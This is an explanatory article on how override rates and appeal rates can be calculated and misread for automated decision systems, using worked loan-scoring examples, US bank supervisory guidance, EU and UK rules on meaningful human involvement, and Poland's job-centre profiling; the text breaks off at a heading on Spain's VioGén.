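# Override Rates and Appeal Rates as Indicators of Automated Decision Systems

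## What override and appeal rates count

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or recommends decisions to staff. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, benefit offices to check who qualifies, and online platforms to remove posts and close accounts. Some systems use machine learning, and others follow fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both kinds. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

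Organisations that run automated decision systems often track two figures. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that staff reject, and the appeal rate is the share of decisions that the people affected contest. Both seem to measure quality, but people interpret them in opposite ways. A bank whose staff override 1% of outputs may have an accurate system, or its staff may be approving outputs without checking them. A benefit office with few appeals may decide well, or its appeals form may be hard to find. The disagreement is partly about facts the organisation has never gathered and partly about arithmetic, which a single application can illustrate.

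### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank's system processes her income, debts and payment history and returns a refusal. A loan officer then reviews the file. If he approves the loan, the bank logs an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation or reverses its output. If he also refuses the loan, the bank logs a review but no override.

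If he agrees, the bank sends her a refusal, which is an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the person concerned. She can then appeal, in which case a second member of staff reviews the case and either keeps the refusal or changes it. A partial change, such as an offer of 6,000 euros, also counts as a reversal.

Suppose that in one month of such applications the system produces 10,000 outputs, 8,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals. Officers review 250 of the refusals and 750 of the approvals, and override 25 of each. The overrides cancel out, so the bank still ends the month with 2,000 refusals. Sixty of the refused applicants appeal. By the time the bank writes its report, it has decided 50 of the appeals and changed the decision in 20 of those.

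| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides among reviewed outputs (the override rate) | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Overrides among all outputs | 50 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Overridden refusals among reviewed refusals | 25 ÷ 250 | 10% |
| Overridden approvals among reviewed approvals | 25 ÷ 750 | 3.3% |
| Appeals among refusals (the appeal rate) | 60 ÷ 2,000 | 3% |
| Appeals among all decisions | 60 ÷ 10,000 | 0.6% |
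| Changed decisions among decided appeals (the reversal rate) | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% |
| Changed decisions among all refusals | 20 ÷ 2,000 | 1% |

Every line is correct, so a bank that wants to show how rarely its staff disagree with the software can report 0.5%, while a critic who looks only at reviewed refusals can report 10% from the same log. Appeal rates allow a similar choice. If 20 people had their refusals changed on appeal, the bank can report that as 1% of its refusals or 40% of the appeals it decided.

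The override rate should be calculated as a share of the outputs that people reviewed, since they can't reject an output they never opened. The appeal rate should be calculated as a share of the decisions that someone could have appealed, which are usually the adverse ones. Even then, each rate describes only the cases in its denominator. If a bank sends its officers the difficult files and leaves 9,000 other outputs unreviewed, a 5% override rate applies only to the difficult files, and the other outputs could be much better or much worse.

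### What goes into the count

The numerator also depends on what counts as an override. The officer might approve 6,000 euros where the system refused 10,000. Or he might notice a mistyped salary, correct it and run the system again, so that the software now recommends approval and the log records agreement. Some banks would count both cases as overrides, and others would count neither.

The system makes no recommendation on some files. The EDPS would like a welfare system to alert a person, and hand over control where necessary, when a claim does not fit the set criteria, for instance when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. This is sensible design, but it produces cases in which the officer has nothing to override. An organisation that counts these cases as reviewed outputs will lower its override rate even if officers override recommendations just as often as before.

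A logged override may also have no effect for the applicant. If the officer's approval doesn't reach the payment software, the bank records an override but the applicant doesn't receive the money. The White House's now-archived *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* asked organisations to make sure that a reviewer's new decision takes effect throughout the automated system, and to undo the consequences of the old one.

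An applicant who asks for an appeal three times could be counted as one appeal or three. The same Blueprint recommended that organisations publish the number and type of requests for human consideration, including figures on repeated requests and waiting times. Someone refused in late December may appeal in January, so a bank that divides January's appeals by January's refusals is comparing two different groups of people. It would do better to follow each month's refusals until the deadline for appeal has passed.

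Override and appeal rates also leave out people who give up before the system reaches a decision. The White House described an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to prove their identity with a smartphone and had no readily available human alternative. Neither rate would have counted an applicant without a smartphone who gave up at that step, because she would have had no refusal to appeal and staff would have had no output to review.

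### One rate, three unknowns

Suppose the bank settles all of this and finds that officers reviewed 1,000 outputs and overrode 50. It still wouldn't know how many of the 1,000 were wrong.

The override rate, *r*, depends on three other quantities. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong by some stated standard. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers override.

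Out of *N* reviewed outputs, *eN* are wrong, and reviewers override a share *d* of those, which makes *edN* overrides. The remaining (1 − *e*)*N* outputs are correct, and reviewers override a share *f* of those, which makes (1 − *e*)*fN* more. Every override belongs to one group or the other. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate equals error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate. This holds regardless of how reviewers think, as long as each output is either right or wrong by the chosen standard and all four rates refer to the same set of reviewed outputs. So an error rate from a laboratory test on other people's applications can't be used here.

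Epidemiologists meet the same equation when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes errs. They can solve it because they usually know how often the test errs. An organisation with nothing except an override log has one equation and three unknowns, and that is a worse position than it may sound. Rearranged, the identity is

*r* = *f* + *e* × (*d* − *f*)

so the override rate follows the error rate only to the extent that reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Take the extreme case of an officer who overrides one file in twenty at random. His *d* and *f* are both 5%, the bracket is zero, and his override rate will be 5% whether the system is perfect or wrong every time. Taken alone, then, a 5% override rate does not rule out any error rate whatever.

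More realistic reviewers still leave a wide range. Here are three systems, each with 1,000 reviewed outputs and 50 overrides.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 15% | 50% |
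| False-override rate | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 190 | 50 |

The last row adds the errors reviewers missed to the errors they made. This assumes there are only two options, so overriding a wrong output always yields the right one.

All three systems have a 5% override rate, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell how differently review affects them. In System A, review works as intended and reduces 50 wrong outputs to 10 wrong decisions. System B is wrong one time in five. Its reviewers miss 170 of the 200 mistakes, and review reduces the total only from 200 to 190. System C is nearly perfect, but its reviewers catch five of its ten mistakes and spoil 45 correct outputs, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 50.

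If A's reviewers moved to B's system, they would override about 184 outputs in 1,000 and leave about 24 wrong decisions. Their override rate would rise from 5% to 18% without any change in their skill, and the people affected by B would be far better off than they were when its override rate was 5%.

Review lowers the number of wrong decisions when more than half of the overrides are corrections. In A, 45 of the 50 overrides are corrections, compared with 30 in B and only 5 in C. A bank could quickly discover C's problem, at little expense, by having someone independent re-examine the 50 overridden files. This would not uncover B's problem, because the 170 wrong outputs that staff accepted are not among the overrides. To find those, the bank needs a random audit (an independent look at decisions drawn by chance) or seeded errors (known mistakes planted among the real files).

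The table counts all mistakes equally, but some may be more serious than others. If each of the five errors that C's reviewers caught would have made someone lose their home, and each of the 45 they introduced delayed an applicant by a week, the reviewers might be worth keeping. The override rate does not measure the severity of errors either.

### Who appeals

People appeal decisions that go against them, so appeal rates tend to miss mistaken approvals. An applicant wrongly refused a loan has a reason to complain, but one who was wrongly approved and will struggle with the repayments in a year has the money and usually doesn't know that anything went wrong. Override rates need not have this limit, because a reviewer can reverse approvals as well as refusals.

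Suppose that, in the month of 10,000 applications, 100 of the 2,000 refusals and 400 of the 8,000 approvals were wrong. Even with a flawless appeals process, in which all 100 wrongly refused applicants appealed and won, the bank would learn of only 100 of its 500 wrong decisions. Its appeal figures would be the same without the 400 wrong approvals. Real processes do worse because some people with a good case never file, so the number of successful appeals to a trustworthy body is at best a minimum for the number of wrong refusals.

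People rarely appeal approvals, so if the bank relaxes its threshold and turns 500 refusals into approvals, it will probably receive fewer appeals, even if many of those 500 applications should have been refused. Wrong approvals come to light later and in other ways, such as when a lender notices missed payments or a benefit office finds an overpayment in a check two years on.

The rule has exceptions, which reduce the bias but do not remove it. A borrower may contest the interest rate on a loan the bank granted, and a claimant may contest an award as too small. Some platforms let the person who reported a post contest the decision to leave it up.

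Overrides can become one-sided in the same way if the organisation sends only one kind of decision for review. A bank that sends only refusals to its officers will never see an officer overturn a wrong approval. In the example, the officers did review approvals, but only 750 of the 8,000.

The two rates also interact, because an appeal contests the final decision, which may be the officer's. Of the 2,000 refusals in the example, 25 began as approvals that an officer overrode. If one of those applicants wins on appeal, the reversal corrects the officer's mistake and confirms the software's original approval. The 25 applicants whose refusals officers changed to approvals have no refusal to appeal. If officers catch the plainest mistakes, the appeals unit receives less clear-cut cases, so better review at the first stage may well lead to fewer reversals at the second.

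### What "wrong" means

All of this leans on the word "wrong", and organisations use it in at least three senses.

In a benefit office, an error usually means a breach of a rule. For example, the regulations grant the benefit to anyone whose income is below a limit, but the system refuses a claimant who meets that condition. Two competent readers of the file should agree that this is an error. Even here, the standard for error has to specify which information the decision is judged on. If the claimant appeals with a payslip the office had never seen, the refusal may have been correct given the file but wrong given her actual income. A reversal alone does not show whether the system misapplied the rule or lacked the information.

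A credit score is a forecast, and it is hard to tell whether an individual forecast was wrong. Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a single default is weak evidence that the system made an error. If the system gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% chance of default and five of them default, the forecasts were accurate for the group, even though five approvals ended badly.

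In other cases, the only available standard is an expert's judgement. The EDPS reports that in 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. That 40% is a rate of disagreement with teachers, and treating it as an error rate assumes that the teachers were right, which the figure doesn't show. Some decisions are easier to check than others. The EDPS notes that checking that a picture shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. Reviewers would probably also disagree with each other more about the offence.

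The choice of standard affects whether an override counts in the identity as a caught mistake or a spoiled correct output. Suppose the system approves a borrower who meets all of the bank's rules, but an experienced officer distrusts the case and overrides the approval. The borrower takes the same loan elsewhere and repays it. The officer spoiled a correct output if the standard is the bank's rules or the loan's outcome, but he caught a mistake if the standard is the judgement of his equally experienced colleagues, who would all have refused the loan. The log contains one override either way. A system can therefore look like A under one standard and like C under another, with no change in the software or the staff.

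### Why organisations collect the rates

Official guidance is one reason organisations track overrides and appeals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, *AI RMF 1.0*. Under item MEASURE 3.3, organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and build these into the metrics they use to evaluate the system. Under MANAGE 4.1, they monitor the system after launch, following a plan that includes mechanisms for "appeal and override". NIST is more tentative about using overrides as data. An appendix suggests that figures on how often humans overrule AI output, and why, "may be useful to collect and analyze", and adds that more study is needed on how much power and incentive people have to challenge such output.

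NIST gives more concrete advice in *Measure*, the measurement chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework. It advises organisations to keep statistics on overrides and on how they resolve disputes, and to analyse the type, rate and results of appeals. It also advises them to measure how many people take part in feedback and how many know that they can. That last measure deserves more attention than it gets, because a low appeal rate is weak evidence when people don't know they can appeal. The Playbook recommends measuring the frequency of overrides but doesn't specify a denominator. NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

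Public bodies use the scheme. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, links its feedback duty to MANAGE 4.1. Under it, the owner of an AI tool should be able to promise that a human will see a complaint and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system.

European law deals more with the power to intervene in automated decisions than with figures on how often people use it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee them to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

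Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the 2027 date applies to the bank in the example. If its system is already running by then, the obligations begin only once the bank or its supplier significantly changes the design. For existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

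Article 14 does not require a particular override rate or require anyone to report one. A bank does not violate the article merely because its officers never use their power to override.

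## A high override rate: faulty system or undisciplined staff

US bank supervisors have paid attention to overrides since the 1990s, when lenders already scored loan applicants by computer and loan officers set some of the scores aside. Supervisors have sometimes concluded from a high override rate that the model needs repair, and at other times that the staff need discipline.

### Cut-off scores

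A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. A bank picks a cut-off score, lends to applicants at or above it and refuses those below. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many state-chartered banks. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the FDIC's 2007 manual on credit cards, describes the choice of cut-off as a balance between approvals and losses.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) for those banks and their examiners. In one example in the bulletin, a score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one. A bank that accepts that ratio, about 1.6% bad accounts, can set its cut-off at 200.

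Officers make a low-side override when they approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override when they refuse one who scored above it. High-side overrides usually happen because damaging information has come to light, according to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, another chapter of the same manual.

The OCC wanted banks to measure low-side and high-side overrides separately. Its low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off who are approved, and its high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off who are refused. The bank in the earlier example overrode 25 of its 2,000 refusals and 25 of its 8,000 approvals, so its low-side rate was 1.25% and its high-side rate was 0.3%. Both are far below the rates among reviewed files, 10% and 3.3%, because the OCC's denominators include applicants whose files no officer opened. The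 OCC's rates are therefore a better guide to how closely the bank keeps to its cut-off than to how often reviewers disagree with the model.

Some banks sent applicants with scores near the cut-off, say between 190 and 210, to an analyst and left those applicants out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides from the top of the band, so that an approval at 200 counts as a low-side override instead of going unreported.

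### The case against the model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The agencies took overrides as evidence that the model "has limitations" or falls short of its purpose in some way. They added that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve performance, are often a sign that the model needs revision or redevelopment. The EDPS similarly regards frequent human intervention as a sign of design deficiencies.

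Whether overrides improve performance depends on their quality, not their number. Suppose officers override only 2% of outputs, but the borrowers they approve against the model's recommendation repay far more reliably than the score predicted. The model needs work despite the low rate, because the officers evidently know something that it leaves out. Officers at another bank might override 15% and make the results worse. The agencies would often count this high rate against the model, but the officers have given no reason to think that their judgement is better than the model's.

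Loan officers often have information that the model doesn't use. The OCC called overrides made for this reason informational, and gave the examples of an applicant with large deposits at the bank and one with enough collateral. Models also become outdated, because developers typically fit them to applicants from two or three years before launch. An officer who has heard that the town's main employer is closing has information that could not have been in the model's data. If officers keep overriding for the same reason and the loans keep performing, the bank should consider adding that reason to the model. The OCC likewise told banks in 1997 to watch override levels for signs that a model was missing important factors.

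Still, an override is a disagreement between two forecasts. In the same 2011 guidance, the agencies discussed benchmarking, in which a bank compares its model with an alternative, and warned that a difference does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. An officer's judgement is a prediction too, and it is hard to see why it should be presumed correct when a rival model is not. The claim that an overridden model "has limitations" is true but uninformative, because every model has them.

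Overrides can also mislead because staff choose which outputs to challenge. The agencies cautioned that people who use a model are less likely to question an output that works to their advantage. An officer with a lending target has an incentive to contest refusals and let doubtful approvals through. Even if the model wrongly approves as many applicants as it wrongly refuses, his overrides will still make it look too strict.

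### The case against the staff

In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC listed the inconsistent use of scoring models, "including excessive overrides", among the problems its examiners had recently found in banks. The OCC worried that too many overrides negate the use of scoring. Ten years later, the FDIC considered a high volume of overrides "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It said a bank has "broken its odds" when it approves people who fail its own criteria.

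Suppose a bank approves 6,000 applicants above its cut-off and expects 2% of them, or 120, to default. Its officers then approve another 400 from below the cut-off, and the score predicts that 10% of these, or 40, will default. If the score is right, the bank has made about 7% more loans and taken on a third more defaults. It may also have set its interest rates and reserves for the original, lower loss rate.

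Overrides also make it harder to test later whether the model still works. The FDIC warned that they can seriously compromise this testing, known as validation. Suppose 10% of applicants with a score of 180 would default if the bank lent to all of them. Officers approve only the few who have good collateral, and 2% of those default. An analyst who later compares scores with outcomes finds that borrowers with a score of 180 repay about as well as borrowers with a score of 220. The OCC treated a flatter relationship between score and repayment as a sign that a model was losing its ability to rank applicants. Here the model still ranks applicants well, but the officers' selection has hidden it, which can happen as easily with skilful overrides as with careless ones.

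However, both agencies made their advice conditional. The OCC urged considerable caution with overrides if the model properly reflects the bank's risk parameters, and the FDIC said much the same of a system that predicts losses effectively. Critics who blame the model for a high override rate dispute that condition. They assume that the staff know better, and so attribute most of the overrides to caught mistakes (*e* × *d* in the earlier identity). Critics who blame the staff assume that the model works, and so attribute most of the overrides to spoiled correct outputs ((1 − *e*) × *f*).

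The central bank of the United Arab Emirates addresses both possibilities in one rule. CBUAE's *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and materially, but it also forbids staff to ignore an approved model's outputs, even when the business is unhappy with them. The teams that develop and validate models must work out whether model weaknesses caused the overrides. That is sensible, but the duty to recalibrate or replace doesn't depend on what they find, so the rule, read literally, would make a bank rework a sound model because its staff kept overriding it.

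### How high is too high

The OCC told banks to write their own policy on maximum override rates instead of setting a general limit, and noted that vendors state a reasonable level in the manuals for their models. It said that whether a rate was excessive depended on the type of loan and on whether the score was meant to inform an officer's judgement or to make the decision. It also accepted a temporary rise while a bank moves from judgement to scoring and staff gain confidence in the new system.

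Bankers nevertheless passed around a figure of 10%. A reader asked the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether examiners really looked for discrimination at lenders that overrode more than 10% of scores. The newsletter replied that this was the "word on the street", at least about the OCC, but that it did not appear in the examination procedures and could change quickly. This is hearsay about what examiners did, and it doesn't show that 10% separates good lenders from bad ones. The newsletter preferred 5% or less as the trigger for an internal audit. It gave no denominator for either figure, so a bank with a low-side override rate of 12% and an overall rate of 4% could be above or below both thresholds, depending on which rate it used.

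A high rate may also come mainly from management policy rather than from the model or the officers. Managers sometimes write special rules for certain kinds of application, and officers make exceptions because those rules require them. The OCC called these exceptions policy overrides.

The cut-off may also be out of date. In the OCC's example, the ratio at a score of 200 falls from 60 good accounts per bad one to 30. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but every score now carries about twice the risk. Officers who notice will probably refuse more people just above the cut-off, which will raise the high-side override rate. The bank can raise the cut-off, which the OCC described as the easiest adjustment available. A new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

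### What repayment records can settle

A bank can check whether the system or the staff was right by looking at how the overridden loans turned out. The FDIC expected examiners to check how banks compare exception loans with loans made within the guidelines. The OCC wanted a special report that tracked all overrides by reason. It distinguished policy and informational overrides from intuitive ones, which rest on "gut feeling".

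The reasons matter because a total can be misleading. Suppose the bank will accept a default rate of up to 5% at its cut-off. The score predicted that 10% of each group in the 400 low-side approvals would default.

| Reason for the override | Loans | Defaults the score predicted | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 160 | 16 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Policy | 80 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
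| Intuitive | 160 | 16 | 28 | 17.5% |
| All low-side overrides | 400 | 40 | 40 | 10% |

The informational overrides were good loans, and whatever the officers knew about those applicants probably belongs in the model. The intuitive overrides did worse than the score predicted, and the bank should stop making them. The policy overrides were as risky as the score predicted, so the managers who wrote the rule have to decide whether they want such loans. Together, the loans performed exactly as the score predicted, so a manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the officers had added nothing. The low-side rate alone could not have shown that both the model and the staff at this bank are at fault.

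The bank needs to compare actual defaults with predicted ones to see whether the officers knew something that wasn't in the model, and with its 5% limit to see whether it should have made the loans. If the intuitive overrides had defaulted at 7%, the rate would have been lower than the score predicted, but the loans would still have been too risky for the bank.

A lender needs different evidence to judge a scoring system than to judge the loan officer who overrides it. Compliance Action advised lenders to look at their bad loans, and argued that a disproportionate number of loans made against the score would be "concrete evidence" that the system works and the loan officer doesn't. That would be decent evidence that the system works. But applicants below the cut-off are supposed to default more often, so if the score is sound, many of them will be among the bad loans even if the officer picked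 the best of the group. To judge the officer, the lender also has to count the repaid loans that the officer made against the score.

Several practical matters can distort the comparison:

- The score's predictions may be wrong for everyone. The FDIC gave the example of a score at which a credit bureau's chart implies one bad account in 20 and the bank experiences five. The bank should therefore also compare overridden loans with loans just above the cut-off from the same months.
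- Officers may give riskier borrowers a smaller credit line, which could reduce defaults without showing that the officers chose well.
- Some banks remove the exception code once a borrower meets the normal criteria. The borrowers who improve then leave the group, and the rest look worse than the officers' original choices were.
- Officers usually choose the reason code themselves, and "additional information" looks better on a file than a hunch.

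The evidence also takes a long time to arrive. According to the OCC, the creditworthiness of accepted applicants may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, and in some parts of small business lending a bank may need several years to collect enough serious delinquencies to test a model. A manager therefore sees this month's override rate about two years before anyone can tell whether the overrides were sound. The OCC and the FDIC told banks to collect this evidence but gave no figures of their own on how overridden loans had performed, so their two readings of a high rate are based on argument and examiners' observations.

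### Applicants who never got the loan

This works only for low-side overrides. When an officer refuses an applicant above the cut-off, there is no repayment record, so the bank cannot tell from its own data whether the officer was right. Suppose officers refuse 300 such applicants, for whom the score predicted a 2% default rate. If the score was right, six would have defaulted and the bank turned away 294 good customers. If the officers were right, perhaps 60 would have defaulted.

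Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. A bank can eventually identify an officer who is too generous, but not one who is too strict. A bank that never lends below its model's cut-off also can't discover from its own loans that the cut-off excludes good borrowers. Low-side overrides provide the only repayment records for applicants below the cut-off, which is an argument for allowing some of them. However, officers handpicked those borrowers, so they may not be representative of the rest.

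The FDIC noted that the sample for a new credit model normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Developers make assumptions about how the rejected applicants would have performed and classify them as good or bad accordingly, an old workaround known as reject inference. They do this because lending to such applicants just to improve the model would cost too much and could do harm.

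Reject inference cannot show whether high-side overrides were right, because the result depends on what the developer assumes. Assuming that refused applicants would have repaid like accepted applicants with the same score treats the officers' extra information as worthless, while counting them all as bad treats the officers as always right. A bank could instead approve a small random share of the applicants whom officers want to refuse. The cost objection is weaker here than below the cut-off, since the model already rates these applicants as acceptable, but few banks would do this where the officer suspects fraud. Credit bureau records may show how a refused applicant handled a loan from another lender, but only if she got one, and its terms may have been different.

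### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), introduced the new text, SR 26-2, and withdrew SR 11-7. In it the Federal Reserve cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but did not mention overrides.

The new text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no passage on overrides either. It omits the earlier statement that a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision, and the earlier instruction to analyse overrides and the reasons for them. The agencies still value feedback from a model's users and recommend outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. They also write that a model that no longer performs as expected may need "overlays, adjustment,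 or redevelopment". An overlay is a correction that a bank applies to a model's output.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on the same day, including the appendix that defined high-side and low-side rates (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The FDIC withdrew its 2017 adoption of SR 11-7. It did not list its 2007 credit card manual for withdrawal (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

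Banks can still track overrides as before. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in several steps. It covers other AI models. The guidance therefore applies to a credit score that a bank builds with conventional machine learning, but not to an AI agent that reads loan files and recommends decisions. The agencies leave the choice of controls for the excluded tools to each bank's own risk management. They also announced that they would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic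 systems. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

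## A low override rate: reliable system or review in name only

When a bank's staff stop overriding its automated system, the system may be reliable, or the staff may have stopped reading the files. The difference matters legally because, in Europe, some protections for the people affected apply only when no human meaningfully takes part in the decision.

### When agreement is good evidence

A reliable system should have a low override rate. Suppose a bank has tested its model thoroughly and knows that about 100 of every 10,000 outputs are wrong. If officers catch 90 of these and mistakenly override ten correct outputs, the override rate is 1%. At a rate of 10%, at least 900 of the 1,000 overrides would be of correct outputs. A manager who demanded more overrides as proof that officers were paying attention would therefore make decisions worse.

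Agreement between officers and the model can also add to the evidence from testing. An experienced officer who reads the file and independently reaches the same result as the model has confirmed it using knowledge of local employers that the model lacks. If hundreds of such officers find little to correct over several years, that is evidence that the model is reliable.

But this argument holds only if officers would have noticed an error and acted on it. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and nobody overrides a correct one. Careful reviewers who catch 90 of the errors leave ten among the 910 outputs they accept, so 1.1% of accepted outputs are wrong. Inattentive reviewers who catch five leave 95 among 995, or 9.5%. The error rate was 10% before review, so the inattentive reviewers' acceptance is hardly evidence that an output is correct. In general, acceptance multiplies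 the odds that an output is correct by (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-override rate. The multiplier is 10 for the careful reviewers and about 1.05 for the inattentive ones, who also have the lower override rate (0.5%, compared with 9%).

The officers also have to judge independently, which is difficult when the model's answer is already on the screen. A rough check is to compare the override rate with how often experts disagree with each other. Suppose two officers who assess the same files separately differ on 10% of them. If officers who can see the model's answer override it only 1% of the time, they are probably not judging each file independently. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a sensible reviewer may leave a borderline decision alone even if she would have decided differently. The bank can then infer from her acceptance only that the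 output wasn't clearly wrong.

### Meaningful human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. An organisation can therefore benefit from including a person in the process even if that person does nothing. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes both passages but notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly argues that both laws address human oversight but fall short on its quality.

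UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it (Article 22A of the UK GDPR). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explained this test in its 2026 findings on recruitment. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. Nor do the people who helped design the system, because they finished their work before anyone applied for the job.

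Most of the employers in the ICO's findings believed their software only supported decisions. They had hiring managers look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she focuses on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made each one with a click.

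An overall override rate could hide this. Suppose the tool marks 200 candidates green and 500 red. The manager reads the green applications closely and turns down 60 of them, then rejects all the red ones at a glance. If every click counts as a review, she has overridden 60 of 700 outputs, nearly 9%. That would look like active oversight, even though nobody has considered the 500 people marked red. An employer would find the problem only by calculating separate rates for green and red, as the OCC wanted banks to do for high-side and low-side overrides.

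The ICO also describes a recruiter whose involvement is meaningful. He reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, and weighs them against other material such as CVs before deciding. If he agreed with the tool about every candidate, his override rate would be zero, but his involvement would still be meaningful.

None of these authorities treats a low override rate as proof of token review. The EDPS comes closest, arguing that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and oversee them accordingly. But this is advice on designing safeguards, in a paper that the EDPS says offers no legal interpretation. It also concerns reliance, which a low override rate may or may not reflect. A regulator who sees a 1% rate still has reason to ask what the reviewers did.

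### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a clerk interviewed the job seeker at a computer, and the software gave each answer or demographic detail between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile could apply for very little help.

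The clerks could change a job seeker's profile, but they did so in just under one case in 100, according to *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that monitors automated decisions. On paper, this is good evidence that the system was reliable, because the clerks met the job seekers in person and still rarely changed the result.

The clerks' working conditions suggest that their review was in name only. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors. The EDPS adds excessive workloads, too little training, unclear guidance on when to override, and results that were hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and where overrides were prohibited, a low rate shows that clerks followed the manager's orders.

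The Polish government's own evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. This makes it even harder to believe that clerks accepted the profiles because they agreed with them. The figures don't measure accuracy, however, since a profile can be correct and still add nothing to what an experienced clerk already knows.

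The override rate may also understate how much discretion the clerks used. GISWatch reports that many clerks treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted it to suit the job seeker's expectations. Clerks chose the interview answers from fixed lists, and a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could perhaps have got one by choosing a different answer. The log would then have shown an accepted result, so some of the 99% may reflect disagreement.

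It is unclear how many profiles were wrong. Critics said the system disadvantaged single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents. Job seekers submitted formal complaints, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that they had no right to appeal the profile itself, so appeals could not reveal errors the clerks had missed. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the scheme, and the government abandoned profiling the following year. The main objection before the court was that parliament should have specified in the law which data the tool could use, so the ruling is not evidence that the profiles were inaccurate.

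The evidence about time, guidance and managers strongly suggests that much of the review in Poland was nominal, a conclusion the 1% override rate could not have supported on its own.

### Spain's police and VioGén

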